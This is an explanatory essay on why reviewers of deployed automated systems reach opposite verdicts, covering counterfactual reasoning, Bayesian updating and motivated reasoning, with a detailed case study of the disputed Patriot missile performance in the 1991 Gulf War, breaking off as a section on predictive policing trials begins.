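# Why reviews of deployed AI systems split along prior beliefs

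## What a review after deployment must establish

A post-deployment review assesses whether an automated system did its job once people had begun to rely on it and, if something went wrong, what or who was at fault. Companies and public agencies review their own systems, and regulators, academics and journalists review them too, usually with less access to the records. Unlike a pre-release test, which covers cases chosen in advance, a review is limited to the cases that happened to arise. People who study the same record often reach opposite verdicts, which tend to match what they believed at the start.

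Suppose a hospital installs software that reads patients' charts and alerts nurses to signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the year before, 200 of every 1,000 sepsis patients died. In the year after, 180 did. A doctor on the ward concludes that the software saves 20 lives per thousand patients. The hospital's statistician finds that the rate was already falling by 20 a year, from 240 to 220 to 200, and concludes that the software did nothing. Both did the arithmetic correctly, and neither has anything to gain from the answer. They disagree about how many patients would have died in the later year without the software, which the hospital's records don't show.

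### The outcome nobody observed

That missing number is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the hospital had not used the system, or had used something else in its place. The effect of a system is the outcome with it minus the outcome without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, wrote this down for a single "unit", which can be a patient, a ward or a whole city, using a model that Holland credited to the statistician Donald Rubin:

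effect on u = Y(u, t) − Y(u, c)

Here u is the unit, t is the system under review, c is the alternative, and Y is whatever the reviewer counts. Holland added that the effect is always "relative to" c and "as measured by" Y. A reviewer who changes the alternative or counts something else gets a different effect from the same system and the same events.

A given patient spends a given night on a ward either with the software or without it, so a review can observe only one of the two outcomes. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. It can be hard to notice in daily life. A person who flicks a switch and sees a lamp come on assumes that it would otherwise have stayed dark, and so feels sure of having seen both outcomes. They would lose that confidence if the lamp had been flickering all afternoon.

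Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume that something stays the same, so that an earlier observation can stand in for the missing one. The doctor assumed that last year's death rate would have held, and the statistician assumed that last year's *trend* would have held. The other is to estimate the average effect over many wards, instead of the effect on one patient, by putting the software on a randomly chosen half of the wards and comparing the two halves. Both ways need assumptions that nobody can test directly. Comparing wards, for instance, requires assuming that nurses do not carry habits from one half to the other. But random assignment needs much weaker assumptions than projecting a trend.

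Most organisations don't use a lottery to decide who gets the system. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, argue that even researchers who build systems for public benefit often stop at deployment, and that their field does not always demand or reward a rigorous check on whether the system helped. Without a trial, the choice of trend can determine whether a system appears to have helped or harmed. If the older figures had pointed to 170 deaths instead of 180, the hospital's improved death rate would mean that the software had caused ten extra deaths per thousand. Analysts can sometimes reduce this problem by calculating bounds, the lowest and highest effects that fit the data, as *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) does with records from before a system's introduction.

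### Four places where reviewers part

Reviewers can disagree about the counterfactual, the outcome measure, the quality and custody of the data, and how much software, data and people each contributed to the result, and all four disagreements could arise at the hospital.

Reviewers can disagree about more than trend lines when they estimate the counterfactual, because they must also choose a comparator, the alternative against which they judge the system. The hospital could have gone without alerts, kept a paper checklist, or spent the licence fee on two more night nurses. The software might save lives compared with no alerts but lose lives compared with the extra nurses. A supporter who cites the first result and a critic who cites the second are making compatible claims, though they will usually think they disagree.

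The outcome measure is the quantity a review counts as success or failure. The doctor counted deaths, but a nurse might count false alarms per shift, and the hospital's managers might count days in intensive care. The software could do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Measures collected for a different purpose can also mislead. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of California's disengagement reports, in which companies testing self-driving cars told the state how often the automated mode gave way to a human driver. The companies chose their own routes, vehicles and testing strategies, and the state did not intend the reports as a ranking. Even accurate totals would not show whose car was safer. The paper adds that a raw count of failures means little without the amount of use, and that a result from one setting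 applies only to that setting.

Data can also be wrong in ways that make the system look better than it is. A reviewer wants ground truth, a record of what happened that does not depend on the system under review. Suppose the hospital counts anyone diagnosed with sepsis as a sepsis patient, and for every 1,000 patients doctors would have diagnosed anyway, the alerts prompt them to diagnose another 111 mild cases. Those 111 patients all recover, as they would have without the alerts. The software has saved no one, but the same 200 deaths are now divided among 1,111 patients instead of 1,000, so the death rate drops from 200 to 180 per thousand. This accounts for all of the improvement the doctor saw.

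Checking for this requires access to the logs, so it matters who holds them. As Lin and colleagues observe, the developer or operator of a system often has the fullest information about how much people used it and how it failed, and may also have an interest in the verdict. Often only the operator can do a meaningful analysis, and they do not conclude that such an analysis is worthless. But an outsider who can't open the logs has to decide how far to trust the people who can, and two outsiders can reasonably decide differently.

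A review that starts from a bad event has to work backwards to its cause. Holland distinguished measuring the effects of causes from deducing the causes of a given effect, and he emphasized measuring effects because he thought statistics had more to offer there. Incident investigators have to deduce causes. Suppose a patient dies after a nurse, who has already dealt with forty false alarms that shift, dismisses an alert at two in the morning. The vendor had set the threshold low, the hospital had accepted the setting, and a laboratory result in the chart was a day old. Several of these factors pass the usual test for a cause, which is that the patient would have lived without it. Two investigators can agree about every event of that night and still disagree about which cause to blame.

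The methods for settling such questions are still new for AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of a single incident as reconstructing what happened and why, across technical, organisational and contextual factors, and calls the practice "nascent" in AI safety. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) covers programs that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. It sorts the causes of incidents into three groups: system factors, which come from design and development; contextual factors, such as the tools available to the agent; and "cognitive errors", the agent's own missteps, which lead most directly to the incident but arise from the other factors. Some causes can fit more than one group. An agent's reward function, the score that its training pushes it to raise, is part of the system, but it also encodes a goal that comes from the task. If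 the score was badly specified, engineers could repair the function or someone could explain the task's goals better. Whether an investigator faults the software or the people who set the task may therefore depend on which repair the investigator has in mind.

### How one report moves two readers

Now suppose the vendor of the sepsis software publishes a favorable report. The doctor thinks there is an 80% chance that the software works, and the statistician thinks there is a 20% chance. These figures are their priors: how probable each of them thought the claim was before seeing the new evidence. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change the report should make, and it is easiest to use in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 80% is odds of 4 to 1 and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of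 Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) sets out alongside its other forms, is then one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the vendor had a 90% chance of publishing a favorable report about software that works, and a 30% chance of publishing one about software that doesn't, the ratio is 3.

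| Reader | Before | Old odds | Likelihood ratio | New odds | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 80% | 4 to 1 | 3 | 12 to 1 | about 92% |
| Statistician who accepts the report | 20% | 1 to 4 | 3 | 3 to 4 | about 43% |
| Statistician who thinks the vendor would have reported success anyway | 20% | 1 to 4 | 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |

If both accept the ratio of 3, both become more favorable and the gap between them shrinks from 60 percentage points to about 49. Four such independent reports would bring the statistician past 95%. But the statistician may think that this vendor had a 90% chance of announcing success whether or not the software worked. The statistician's ratio is then 1, so the statistician stays at 20% while the doctor goes up to 92%. The gap grows to 72 points, though neither has made an error of logic. A hundred more reports from the same vendor wouldn't change the statistician's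 estimate, as long as the statistician judges them all the same way.

The other disagreements also affect the likelihood ratio. A reader who thinks deaths would have fallen anyway gives the fall a ratio near 1, and so does a reader who suspects that the extra mild cases explain it. Most of the argument about a particular record is over this ratio, although reviewers' disagreements tend to be blamed on their priors. A good study can establish the ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists often design experiments so that everyone can know how probable each result would be if the claim were true. Only the priors then remain in dispute.

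In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) worked out when two readers can honestly move their beliefs in opposite directions, a stronger divergence than when only one of them moves. This can't happen if the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true and both readers agree on how. It becomes possible when another factor also affects the evidence and the readers hold different beliefs about that factor. In their simplest illustration, two people glance at an unfinished chess game and agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

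Jern and colleagues give a fuller example that is closer to a policy review. Two readers start out 80% and 20% confident that a policy works, in this case the death penalty as a deterrent to crime, and each thinks it 80% likely that experts lean the other way. Both assume that a study has a 90% chance of finding the truth when expert opinion is right, but only a 50% chance when it is wrong, because researchers' expectations then bias them against the facts. The readers then see two studies with opposite results. The believer reasons that if the policy works, the experts are probably wrong, and the studies could easily disagree. If it doesn't work, the experts are probably right, and the studies would most likely agree. The believer therefore considers the split about 1.8 times as likely if the policy works, and the sceptic considers it about 1.8 times as likely if it doesn't. The believer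 ends at about 88% and the sceptic at about 12%. They do not claim that real people reason this way, only that polarization by itself does not rule it out. Jern and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for a 1991 study by Plous, in which supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about the same safely contained breakdown and each side became surer of its view.

Distrust has to be consistent, though. If the sepsis vendor was equally likely to announce success whether or not the software worked, it was also equally likely to admit failure. The statistician who ignores the good report would then have to ignore a bad one too, which few sceptics would do. A more believable sceptic might put the chance of a favorable report at 99% if the software works and 97% if it doesn't. Good news then raises the statistician's belief that the software works from 20% to just over 20%, and bad news lowers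 it to below 8%. This uneven response is sound, though a supporter would probably call it bias, because an admission of failure from this vendor would be rare and therefore informative. If each result is weighted by the probability of its report, the statistician's average belief after reading is still 20%.

Standard Bayesian reasoning always requires that balance. A reader who can foresee becoming more convinced, whatever the review finds, has broken it. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, points out that on the standard assumptions such predictable polarization has to be irrational, and that differences in background beliefs or in trust do not excuse it. (Dorst thinks it can be rational all the same, and gives up the standard assumptions to say so.)

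### Wanting an answer

So far both readers have wanted to know whether the software works, but people often want it to work or want it to fail. Motivated reasoning means searching for, weighing or interpreting evidence in a way that leads to the conclusion one wants. The classic account is *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. Kunda separated the goal of being accurate, which leads people to use the methods they think most appropriate, from "directional" goals, which lead them to use the methods most likely to give the answer they want. People reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they often have to accept conclusions they dislike. But they search their memory selectively for supporting material, and don't notice that a different wish would have led them to different material. Kunda,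 borrowing a phrase from earlier psychologists, called this an "illusion of objectivity".

Suppose the doctor had campaigned for the hospital to buy the software. The doctor compares this year with last year, finds 20 fewer deaths per thousand, and stops there. If deaths had gone up, the doctor would have asked about the flu season and the new admissions policy, and kept asking until something explained the rise. These questions are fair, but the doctor is wrong to ask them only when the news is bad. A motivated reader weighs evidence by the conclusion it supports, rather than by how such evidence comes about, as an honest reader with a strong prior would.

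In practice, it is hard to separate accuracy-seeking from motivated reasoning, and researchers draw the line in slightly different places. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, allow an accuracy-seeking reader to discount a study because they distrust its source, but not simply because it conflicts with the belief in question. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, are more lenient. They found that people rate arguments on their own side as more persuasive, and they accept that rational inference could explain this if people sincerely believe their side tends to back better policies.

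Wherever the line between reasonable and biased updating falls, a reader's verdict does not show which side the reader was on. Under the odds rule, an outsider who knows what the statistician believed before and after the vendor's report can always work out a likelihood ratio that connects the two beliefs, and a reader who sincerely held that ratio would be blameless. Little and Nunnari argue that judging whether someone updated correctly requires knowing the true likelihood of the information, which nobody knows for real political information. A statistician who stays at 20% may have had good grounds to distrust the vendor, or may have disliked the software from the start and found the distrust convenient. This problem is old, and Kunda reported that by the 1970s critics were already reinterpreting the evidence for self-serving judgments as the effect of prior beliefs and expectations.

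*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* proves that, in its model, every reader with a directional motive has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a reader without the motive who would hold identical beliefs after any evidence. Comparing how two camps respond to the same information therefore can't reveal bias in either camp or rule it out, because a biased reader and an unbiased one could reach the same verdict.

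The remedy depends on people's motives. Druckman and McGrath argue that persuading doubters who seek accuracy requires meeting or changing their standards of credibility, while people who are protecting a conclusion will not move unless something changes or satisfies their motives. In the hospital, an independent audit of the logs might persuade a statistician who distrusts the vendor, but it would probably do little to persuade one who simply wants the software gone.

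Better evidence about motive has to come from how people reached their verdict. Researchers look for it in the laboratory by, for example, changing the order in which people receive information. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) proposes examining the steps of an analysis to see whether the analyst searches longer after an unwelcome result, and whether the analyst's idea of the correct method depends on the answer that method gives. Yang studied AI agents, which leave a log of every command. Human reviewers seldom leave such a complete record, though a long public dispute, with drafts, rebuttals and testimony, can come fairly close.

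The dispute over Patriot, the American missile-defense system used in the 1991 Gulf War, is among the best documented. Patriot was automated software with no machine learning, but it belongs with the later systems because its reviewers had the same difficulties. Nobody could observe what the incoming missiles would have done without it, and the two sides counted success differently.

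## Patriot missiles in the 1991 Gulf War

In January and February 1991 Iraq fired ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and Patriot batteries tried to shoot them down. Nobody had used a defense against ballistic missiles in combat before. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) estimates that about 80 missiles came down in or near the two countries and that Patriot "engaged" about 44 of them, 28 over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel. The Pentagon counts a missile as engaged if a battery launches at least one interceptor at it, whatever the result. The American Physical Society, an association of physicists, had appointed Sullivan and colleagues as a panel in 1993 to examine the argument over Patriot's performance, which began in 1991.

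### How Patriot engaged a Scud

A Patriot battery had a radar, a control station and eight launchers with four interceptors each. The radar tracked both the incoming missile and the interceptor. The interceptor also picked up radar signals reflected off the target and relayed them to the computer on the ground, which sent back steering commands. The interceptor was meant to fly up the target's path and meet it almost head-on. A small radar in the interceptor then sensed the target and set off a charge that threw out about 900 metal pellets. If that radar found no target in time, the interceptor blew itself up, so people who saw an explosion in the sky could not tell whether the interceptor had hit anything.

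A Patriot had to explode at very nearly the right moment. In *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, Lewis and Postol (1993) estimated that the two missiles approached each other at 3 to 3.5 km a second and that the Patriot's pellets flew at 2.5 km a second at most. A Patriot that exploded just behind a warhead could not harm it, because the pellets would never catch up.

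The Army designed Patriot to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it for Soviet missiles that were slower than Iraq's. Iraq's missile, the Al-Hussein, was a modified Soviet Scud, and nearly everyone still called it a Scud. Iraqi engineers had doubled its range to about 600 km by cutting the warhead from about 1,000 kg to 300 kg and lengthening the fuel tanks. These changes made the missile light at the front and less stable, and it hit the atmosphere much faster than the original. Sullivan and colleagues explain that it typically broke apart on the way down, with the warhead section falling in front, sometimes in a corkscrew, and debris following. Patriot's computer often failed to distinguish the warhead from the debris. At least 45% of the 158 Patriots launched in the war went after debris or false targets, according to the House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the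 Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*.

A recording of each engagement would have settled most of the later dispute. The Army did not routinely attach data recorders to its Patriot control units, apparently because it feared the recorders would make the system malfunction. An operator could press a button to print a snapshot of the radar track, but few people remember to do that during a missile attack. The Israelis attached recorders to a few units late in the war but collected very little data, and nobody made such recordings in Saudi Arabia.

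### The Army's falling scores

According to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992), President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, on February 15, 1991, that the missile had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. In March an Army official gave Congress a figure of 45 out of 47, or 96%. By May the Army was claiming 80% in Saudi Arabia and 50% in Israel, or 69% overall. In April 1992, although no more Scuds had been fired, it lowered those figures to 70% and 40%, or 59% overall, which remained the official position.

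The definition of success also changed. Early statements described Scuds as "intercepted" or "successfully engaged", which could mean little more than that a Patriot had exploded near one. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992), a review by a Congressional Research Service analyst, sets out the definitions that the Army adopted after those early statements. A "warhead kill" meant that Patriot had made the warhead explode or burn, or had turned it into a dud. A "mission kill" meant that Patriot had pushed the Scud off course and the defended area had suffered no significant damage. A "no kill" required a large explosion on the ground that caused significant damage. The 59% combined 22 warhead kills with 4 mission kills, two of which were warheads that had exploded with reduced force.

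A warhead that blew up in empty desert fits none of these definitions well, but the Army would usually have counted it as a success, because it assumed that Patriot had destroyed the warhead if nobody reported damage. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), testimony from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, explained why this assumption was unsafe. The Army's main source on ground damage in Saudi Arabia was a draft report by one engineer who had spent 24 days in the country. He reached each site days or weeks after the impact, when people had often filled in the crater and removed the debris. His report covered about a third of the Saudi engagements, but the Army cited it for all of them. Some units had never looked for damage, and one photograph said to show a warhead disabled by Patriot actually showed a fuel tank.

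Hildreth thought it reasonable to assume that a lack of damage meant the warhead had been destroyed in a dense city, where someone would notice a 300 kg warhead going off. But in about a fifth of the claimed warhead kills, the warhead might have been heading for open or thinly populated land. Hildreth also found a case in which the Army relied on an engineer's report to say there was no damage, although Saudi officers had confirmed damage and journalists had seen a Scud or its fuel tank lying in the street.

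Even when a warhead clearly failed to explode, Patriot may not have been the cause. The House Committee on Governmental Operations noted that some Scuds that Patriot never engaged also broke up and landed as duds or only partly burned. One of the four duds the Army recovered had landed in Israel before Patriot arrived. How strongly a dud counts as evidence for Patriot depends on how many Scuds would have failed anyway, and nobody had a good estimate of that counterfactual.

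The operators' own reports were no more reliable. Crews counted a kill when a symbol appeared on the screen, but the symbol appeared when an interceptor's signal cut off at the expected moment. Patriot's chief engineer told GAO that the fuse could go off at up to six times the maximum distance at which it could do harm, and the system would still record a kill. Davis found several cases where operators had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched.

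In September 1992 GAO reviewed the revised Army study, concentrating on the quarter of engagements, about 11, that the Army scored as warhead kills with high confidence. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence for about 9% of engagements, or roughly four Scuds. Strong evidence meant a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, or a radar track in which the Scud slowed sharply and shed debris after the intercept. The report found weaker evidence for another 16%, such as a track showing that a Patriot had come close. GAO's point was that the data could not support any success rate, but people have since quoted the 9% as one. If all four strong cases were real, 9% is the lowest rate consistent with the record. The Army's 59% is the highest that any official still defended.

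### Measuring a miss with a ruler

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started the public argument with an article in the winter of 1991–92. He had found that Scuds did more damage in Israel after Patriot arrived than before. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was hard to reconcile with a defense that stopped 96% of Scuds. Postol and a colleague, George Lewis, then examined night-time footage that television crews had shot, mostly from hotel roofs.

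Lewis and Postol's method relies on the fireball of an exploding Patriot. Air stops the hot gas within a few meters, so the fireball stays in place while the Scud keeps falling. They could therefore use the fireball as a fixed point to correct for the shaking of a hand-held camera. They froze the tape on a large monitor and measured with a millimeter ruler how far the Scud moved from one frame to the next. They then found the first frame showing a fireball and measured the gap between the Scud and the fireball's center, using the Scud's movement per frame as their unit.

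A news camera takes 30 frames a second. In that time a Scud falling at about 2 km a second moves some 70 m. A Patriot might explode just after one frame, in which case the Scud would have moved almost 70 m further by the next. A perfect hit could therefore look like a miss of up to one frame-distance. Lewis and Postol allowed for this by subtracting one:

true miss ≥ (N − 1) × J

J is the distance the Scud appears to move between frames, and N is the measured gap divided by J. An attempt counted as a "clear miss" only if N was 3 or more. If the camera was watching from the side, this meant the Patriot exploded at least 2 × 70 = 140 m from the Scud. Its pellets were lethal at 5 to 10 m.

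The guarantee weakens if the camera was pointed partly along the Scud's path, since movement towards a camera hardly shows. At an angle of 6 degrees, the low end of what Lewis and Postol considered typical, J shrinks to about 7 m, and a gap of three frame-distances guarantees only that the Patriot missed by at least about 15 m. That is still outside the lethal range, and most of the gaps were far larger. The average was about ten frame-distances, and none fell between zero and three, where the result would have been doubtful. In one engagement over Riyadh on January 26, the first Patriot exploded nine frame-distances behind the Scud, or about 630 m if it was in the Scud's wake.

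When the fireball covered the Scud, Lewis and Postol could not measure the miss distance with a ruler, so they looked at what happened next. Postol (1992), in *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War*, described one such case to Congress. A fireball hid the warhead, and a tenth of a second later a bright point came out of it and kept falling. About 11 seconds after that, there was a flash on the ground. Postol concluded that the Patriot had homed in on a piece of fuel tank falling beside the warhead.

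By the time the panel reported, Lewis and Postol had scored 32 attempts against up to 17 Scuds in this way and found 24 clear misses and 8 overlaps. They had partial footage of another 12 Scuds, which they scored mostly by flashes or damage on the ground. In all, they counted 28 failures, one Scud that may have fallen outside the defended area, and no destroyed warheads. They may have counted two Scuds twice because they appeared in more than one video, so the number of failures was between 26 and 28.

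Sullivan and colleagues compared this count with the Army's. A success rate of 59% in 44 engagements means 26 successes and 18 failures, but Lewis and Postol had at least 26 failures on film. The two scores could not both be right, even if every unfilmed engagement was a success. The panel then tried a harsher test, keeping only the Scuds for which there was a flash or extensive damage on the ground. This left 19 failures, one more than the Army's total for the whole war, so the scores still conflicted even if all 25 other engagements succeeded. The panel admitted that the strict contradiction disappears if two of the 19 were Scuds that the Army said Patriot had deflected.

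### The case against the videos

The Army and Raytheon held that news footage could not show the outcome of an engagement. An Army study at the White Sands missile range had reached that conclusion, but the panel called it cursory, and it had relied almost entirely on newscasts that editors had already cut and spliced. Nine days after reporting on the Army's evidence, GAO told a congressman in *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) that the videos were unreliable too, because the cameras were too slow, the pictures had no depth and the clips might have mixed up different engagements. GAO was passing on the opinion of experts and said that it had not done a technical review of the videos.

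Peter Zimmerman, a physicist then at a Washington think tank, expanded on the objection about camera speed. He told Congress that a perfect interception will almost always look like a Patriot going off too late, because the Scud moves on before the camera catches the explosion. This is true of gaps up to one frame-distance, but Lewis and Postol had excluded those. Zimmerman also used the width of the fireballs to estimate the gaps, assuming a fireball was about 9 m across. He withdrew this analysis at a meeting in May 1993 and accepted that the fireballs in the videos were far bigger.

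Another early complaint was that batteries fired about three interceptors at each Scud, so most interceptors would miss even if every Scud was stopped. The panel agreed, so it compared the scores for whole engagements.

The most serious reply came from Raytheon, where Robert Stein was a vice president and John Kantelis an engineer. In *Response to Science & Global Security Article “Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War”*, Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999) argued that Lewis and Postol had set a test that Patriot could hardly pass. A few pellets might pierce a warhead's casing or wreck its fuse without pushing it off course. Lewis and Postol would count that as a failure, because the warhead would come out of the fireball looking much as before, hit the ground hard and perhaps make a flash. The three wrote that this test required a Patriot to make a Scud disintegrate,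 which nobody had ever claimed it did. They accepted only the eight failures with extensive damage on the ground.

This objection is strongest against the ground flashes, and the panel's contradiction depends on those flashes. Without them, and without the cases where a light merely came out of the fireball on the same path, the videos show 14 failures, eight with heavy damage and six more in which every interceptor on film clearly missed. That is fewer than the 18 failures implied by the Army's count, so the count could be right, but only if Patriot succeeded in 26 of the other 30 engagements.

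Stein and colleagues pointed out that the flashes were not necessarily exploding warheads, because anything heavy and fast can make a flash when it hits the ground. By the panel's own figures, an intact Scud would land with about 2,700 million joules of kinetic energy, more than twice what its explosive could release. Tests of an anti-tank missile with no explosive had produced similar-looking flashes, and so had tungsten cubes weighing 7.5 grams. But most Scuds broke up, and the panel knew of no video of an intact one reaching the ground. A detached warhead would land with only about 74 million joules of kinetic energy, a fifteenth of the energy in its explosive.

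Sullivan and colleagues also argued that the flashes lasted about as long as they would expect from this explosive, a mixture of TNT and aluminum powder that keeps burning after it detonates. Six of the 18 flashes were associated with extensive damage. Their most telling comparison was among Scuds filmed in the same shot as a Patriot explosion. Nine of these flashed when they landed, but a tenth, which the Army later recovered as a dud, did not. If impact alone caused the flashes, the dud should have made one too. However, this is only one dud, and the camera may have stopped following it just before it landed.

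The panel also made a weaker argument. The Army had reported only three duds among the Scuds that Patriot engaged, so the panel reasoned that all the other warheads reaching the ground must have exploded. Stein and colleagues replied that the panel had misread "dud", which the Army used only when it found enough of a warhead to be sure. They wrote that other warheads had left craters too small to have come from a large explosion, and that some of those warheads had failed because of Patriot. If that is right, we can infer very little about the flashes from the number of duds.

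Stein and colleagues also had evidence that conflicted with some of the video scores. In four of the engagements with no reported damage, the case for failure was that every interceptor on film had clearly missed. The Army had scored two of these as successes, and they reported that in both, searchers had recovered Scud debris with Patriot fragment holes or pieces of Patriot in it. Stein and colleagues thought the conflict arose because Lewis and Postol had treated the two missiles as meeting head-on, when their paths could cross at a substantial angle. A simpler possibility is that a Patriot the camera missed had hit the Scud. The panel had already warned that such scores were only as good as the evidence that there was no unseen interceptor. On either explanation, two of the failures may have been hits. Holes in debris do not prove that the warhead was harmless when it landed, but GAO had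 called this sort of evidence strong.

One panel member, O'Dean Judd of Los Alamos National Laboratory, also had reservations, which he added in a postscript, about whether the bright leading object in the videos was really the warhead. The others thought it was because it took about 12 seconds to reach the ground, as a warhead would, while an empty fuel tank would take 25 to 50. They also argued that if the real warhead was falling unseen in front of the light, nearly all of the clear misses were even wider than they looked, because the Patriots had exploded behind the light. But the panel could not fully explain why the object was so bright, and it rejected Lewis and Postol's explanation, air friction. Judd still agreed that the videos were useful and the basic method was sound, and thought that a full answer might need information that was not public.

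On balance, the videos make a high success rate very hard to believe, but they don't prove that Patriot destroyed no warheads. The panel's "absolute contradiction" holds only for readers who accept that most of the flashes were explosions.

### Did earlier commitments predict the verdicts?

The Army office that ran the Patriot program also evaluated the missile's performance, with a team of nine officials and help from Raytheon, which had received $520,000 for its analysis by April 1992. Hildreth noted that officials used Patriot's reputation to justify more money for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the plan to shield the United States from nuclear missiles. According to the House Committee on Governmental Operations' summary of the Army's revised study, the Army called Patriot's work "a miracle performance" and said it knew Patriot was operationally successful, but conceded that it had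 no scientific proof.

Postol had analyzed missile defenses for the Navy, and much of his first article attacked people who drew lessons from Patriot for the Strategic Defense Initiative. He told Congress that he strongly supported sound research on strategic defense, as a witness accused of hostility would be expected to say. He also said that before the war he might have thought a 10% success rate pretty good, which suggests that he never expected much of Patriot and that his verdict also fits his prior beliefs.

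The Israelis fit the pattern less well. Patriots were protecting their cities, and their government had told people to rely on the missiles, so it had good reason to hope they worked. Yet former defense minister Moshe Arens and former military chief of staff Dan Shomron said on Israeli television in 1993 that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. Arens repeated this on American television in 1996. The journalist Reuven Pedatzur had told Congress much the same in 1992, after interviewing Israeli officers. He added that people from Raytheon and the US Army had taken part in the Israeli wartime study. Israel searched impact sites quickly and thoroughly after each attack, so its officials probably had better data than anyone in Saudi Arabia.

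Israel was developing its own interceptor, the Arrow, and could gain from the Patriot's failings. The Israelis also used a stricter measure of success. U.S. Army officials told GAO that an Israeli assessment had counted any explosion on the ground as a failure, even one from a fuel tank, whereas the Army considered only what the warhead did.

| Who and when | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
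| Army, March 1991 | Interception | 45 of 47 (96%) |
| Army, May 1991 | Patriot destroyed, disabled or diverted the warhead | 69% |
| Army, April 1992 | The same, or the warhead exploded with little force | 59% |
| GAO, September 1992 | Strong evidence that Patriot destroyed the warhead | About 9% |
| Lewis and Postol, by 1999 | Patriot destroyed the warhead, in filmed engagements | 0 of 27 to 29 |
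| Israeli officials, 1993 | Interception over Israel | At most 1 of about 16 |

Some people changed their positions, but nobody switched sides. Zimmerman dropped an analysis that helped Patriot's case but kept his opinion of the videos. The Army lowered its claimed success rate by 37 percentage points in 13 months. *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*, in *Time*, reported that the last reduction came out at the hearing where Hildreth testified that the 1991 data would support a claim of just one warhead kill. In 2000, Lewis and Postol were still defending their findings in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, a reply to their critics that reused the panel's title.

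In a chapter on the dispute in *The Golem at Large* (1998), the sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch argue that the participants disagreed about what counted as success. Patriot could succeed by hitting Scuds, disabling warheads, saving lives, calming people down or keeping Israel out of the war, which the United States badly wanted. Someone who lost the argument on one of these measures could move to another. Postol conceded one of them outright, calling Patriot a success for its "tremendous positive psychological and political impact".

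Their account explains why "Did Patriot work?" had no single answer. It explains less about the panel's comparison, in which both sides were mostly counting the same thing, the warheads that got through and exploded. That count had a true value, but agreeing on what success meant would not have revealed it. Finding it required comparing the footage with the Army's records for each Scud.

### Three lessons and a refusal

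The first of three lessons Sullivan and colleagues drew was that the office that buys a weapon and the company that makes it should not be the only ones to study its performance, however honest and capable they are, because they have too much at stake. Other fields usually address this problem with independent investigation boards. Stein and his co-authors, two of them Raytheon employees, wrote that they almost completely agreed with the panel's lessons, though they disputed most of its findings.

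The second lesson was to send technical staff into the field with a new weapon to collect and preserve data, since its operators will be too busy fighting. The war's worst Patriot failure supports this lesson. In February 1991, a Scud hit an Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a software error that grew the longer the system ran. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so its radar was looking for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky. GAO also found that two weeks before the attack, the Army had received Israeli data indicating some loss of accuracy.

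The panel's third lesson was to treat combat as a continuation of testing. No test range can reproduce a war, and no one had tested Patriot against missiles that fell apart as they came down.

The panel also proposed settling the argument with a joint study that would combine the videos with the Army's secret records. If the Army would not release everything, its score for each Scud and its confidence in that score would be enough to show where the two sides differed. In March 1994 the American Physical Society wrote to the Pentagon offering to do the work. The Pentagon replied in May that another independent review would not add significantly to its understanding of Patriot's performance and would be of little use for future upgrades. When the panel published its article five years later, the Army's scores for individual Scuds were still secret.

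## Predictive policing

Police departments can test a new system by choosing at random which districts will use it, or on which days, and several American departments have done so since 2011. An army at war cannot test its missiles this way, because it would have to leave some cities undefended. The police trials should therefore have left less room for dispute than the Patriot record, but most were too small to detect a realistic effect, and supporters and critics have drawn opposite conclusions from the same uncertain results.

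Predictive policing means using statistics to forecast crime and sending police to prevent it. Some software marks city blocks where, say, a burglary is likely during the next shift, so that officers can spend time there. Other software lists people at high risk of shooting someone or being shot. Evidence about one kind is of little use for judging the other, since a police car on a street corner and an officer at someone's front door could have quite different effects.

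### Software against analysts in Los Angeles

Between 2011 and 2013, police in Los Angeles and the English county of Kent compared forecasting software with their own crime analysts. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reported the results. Five of the seven authors held stock in PredPol, the company that sold the software, and two of them had founded it. The other two authors worked for the police forces.

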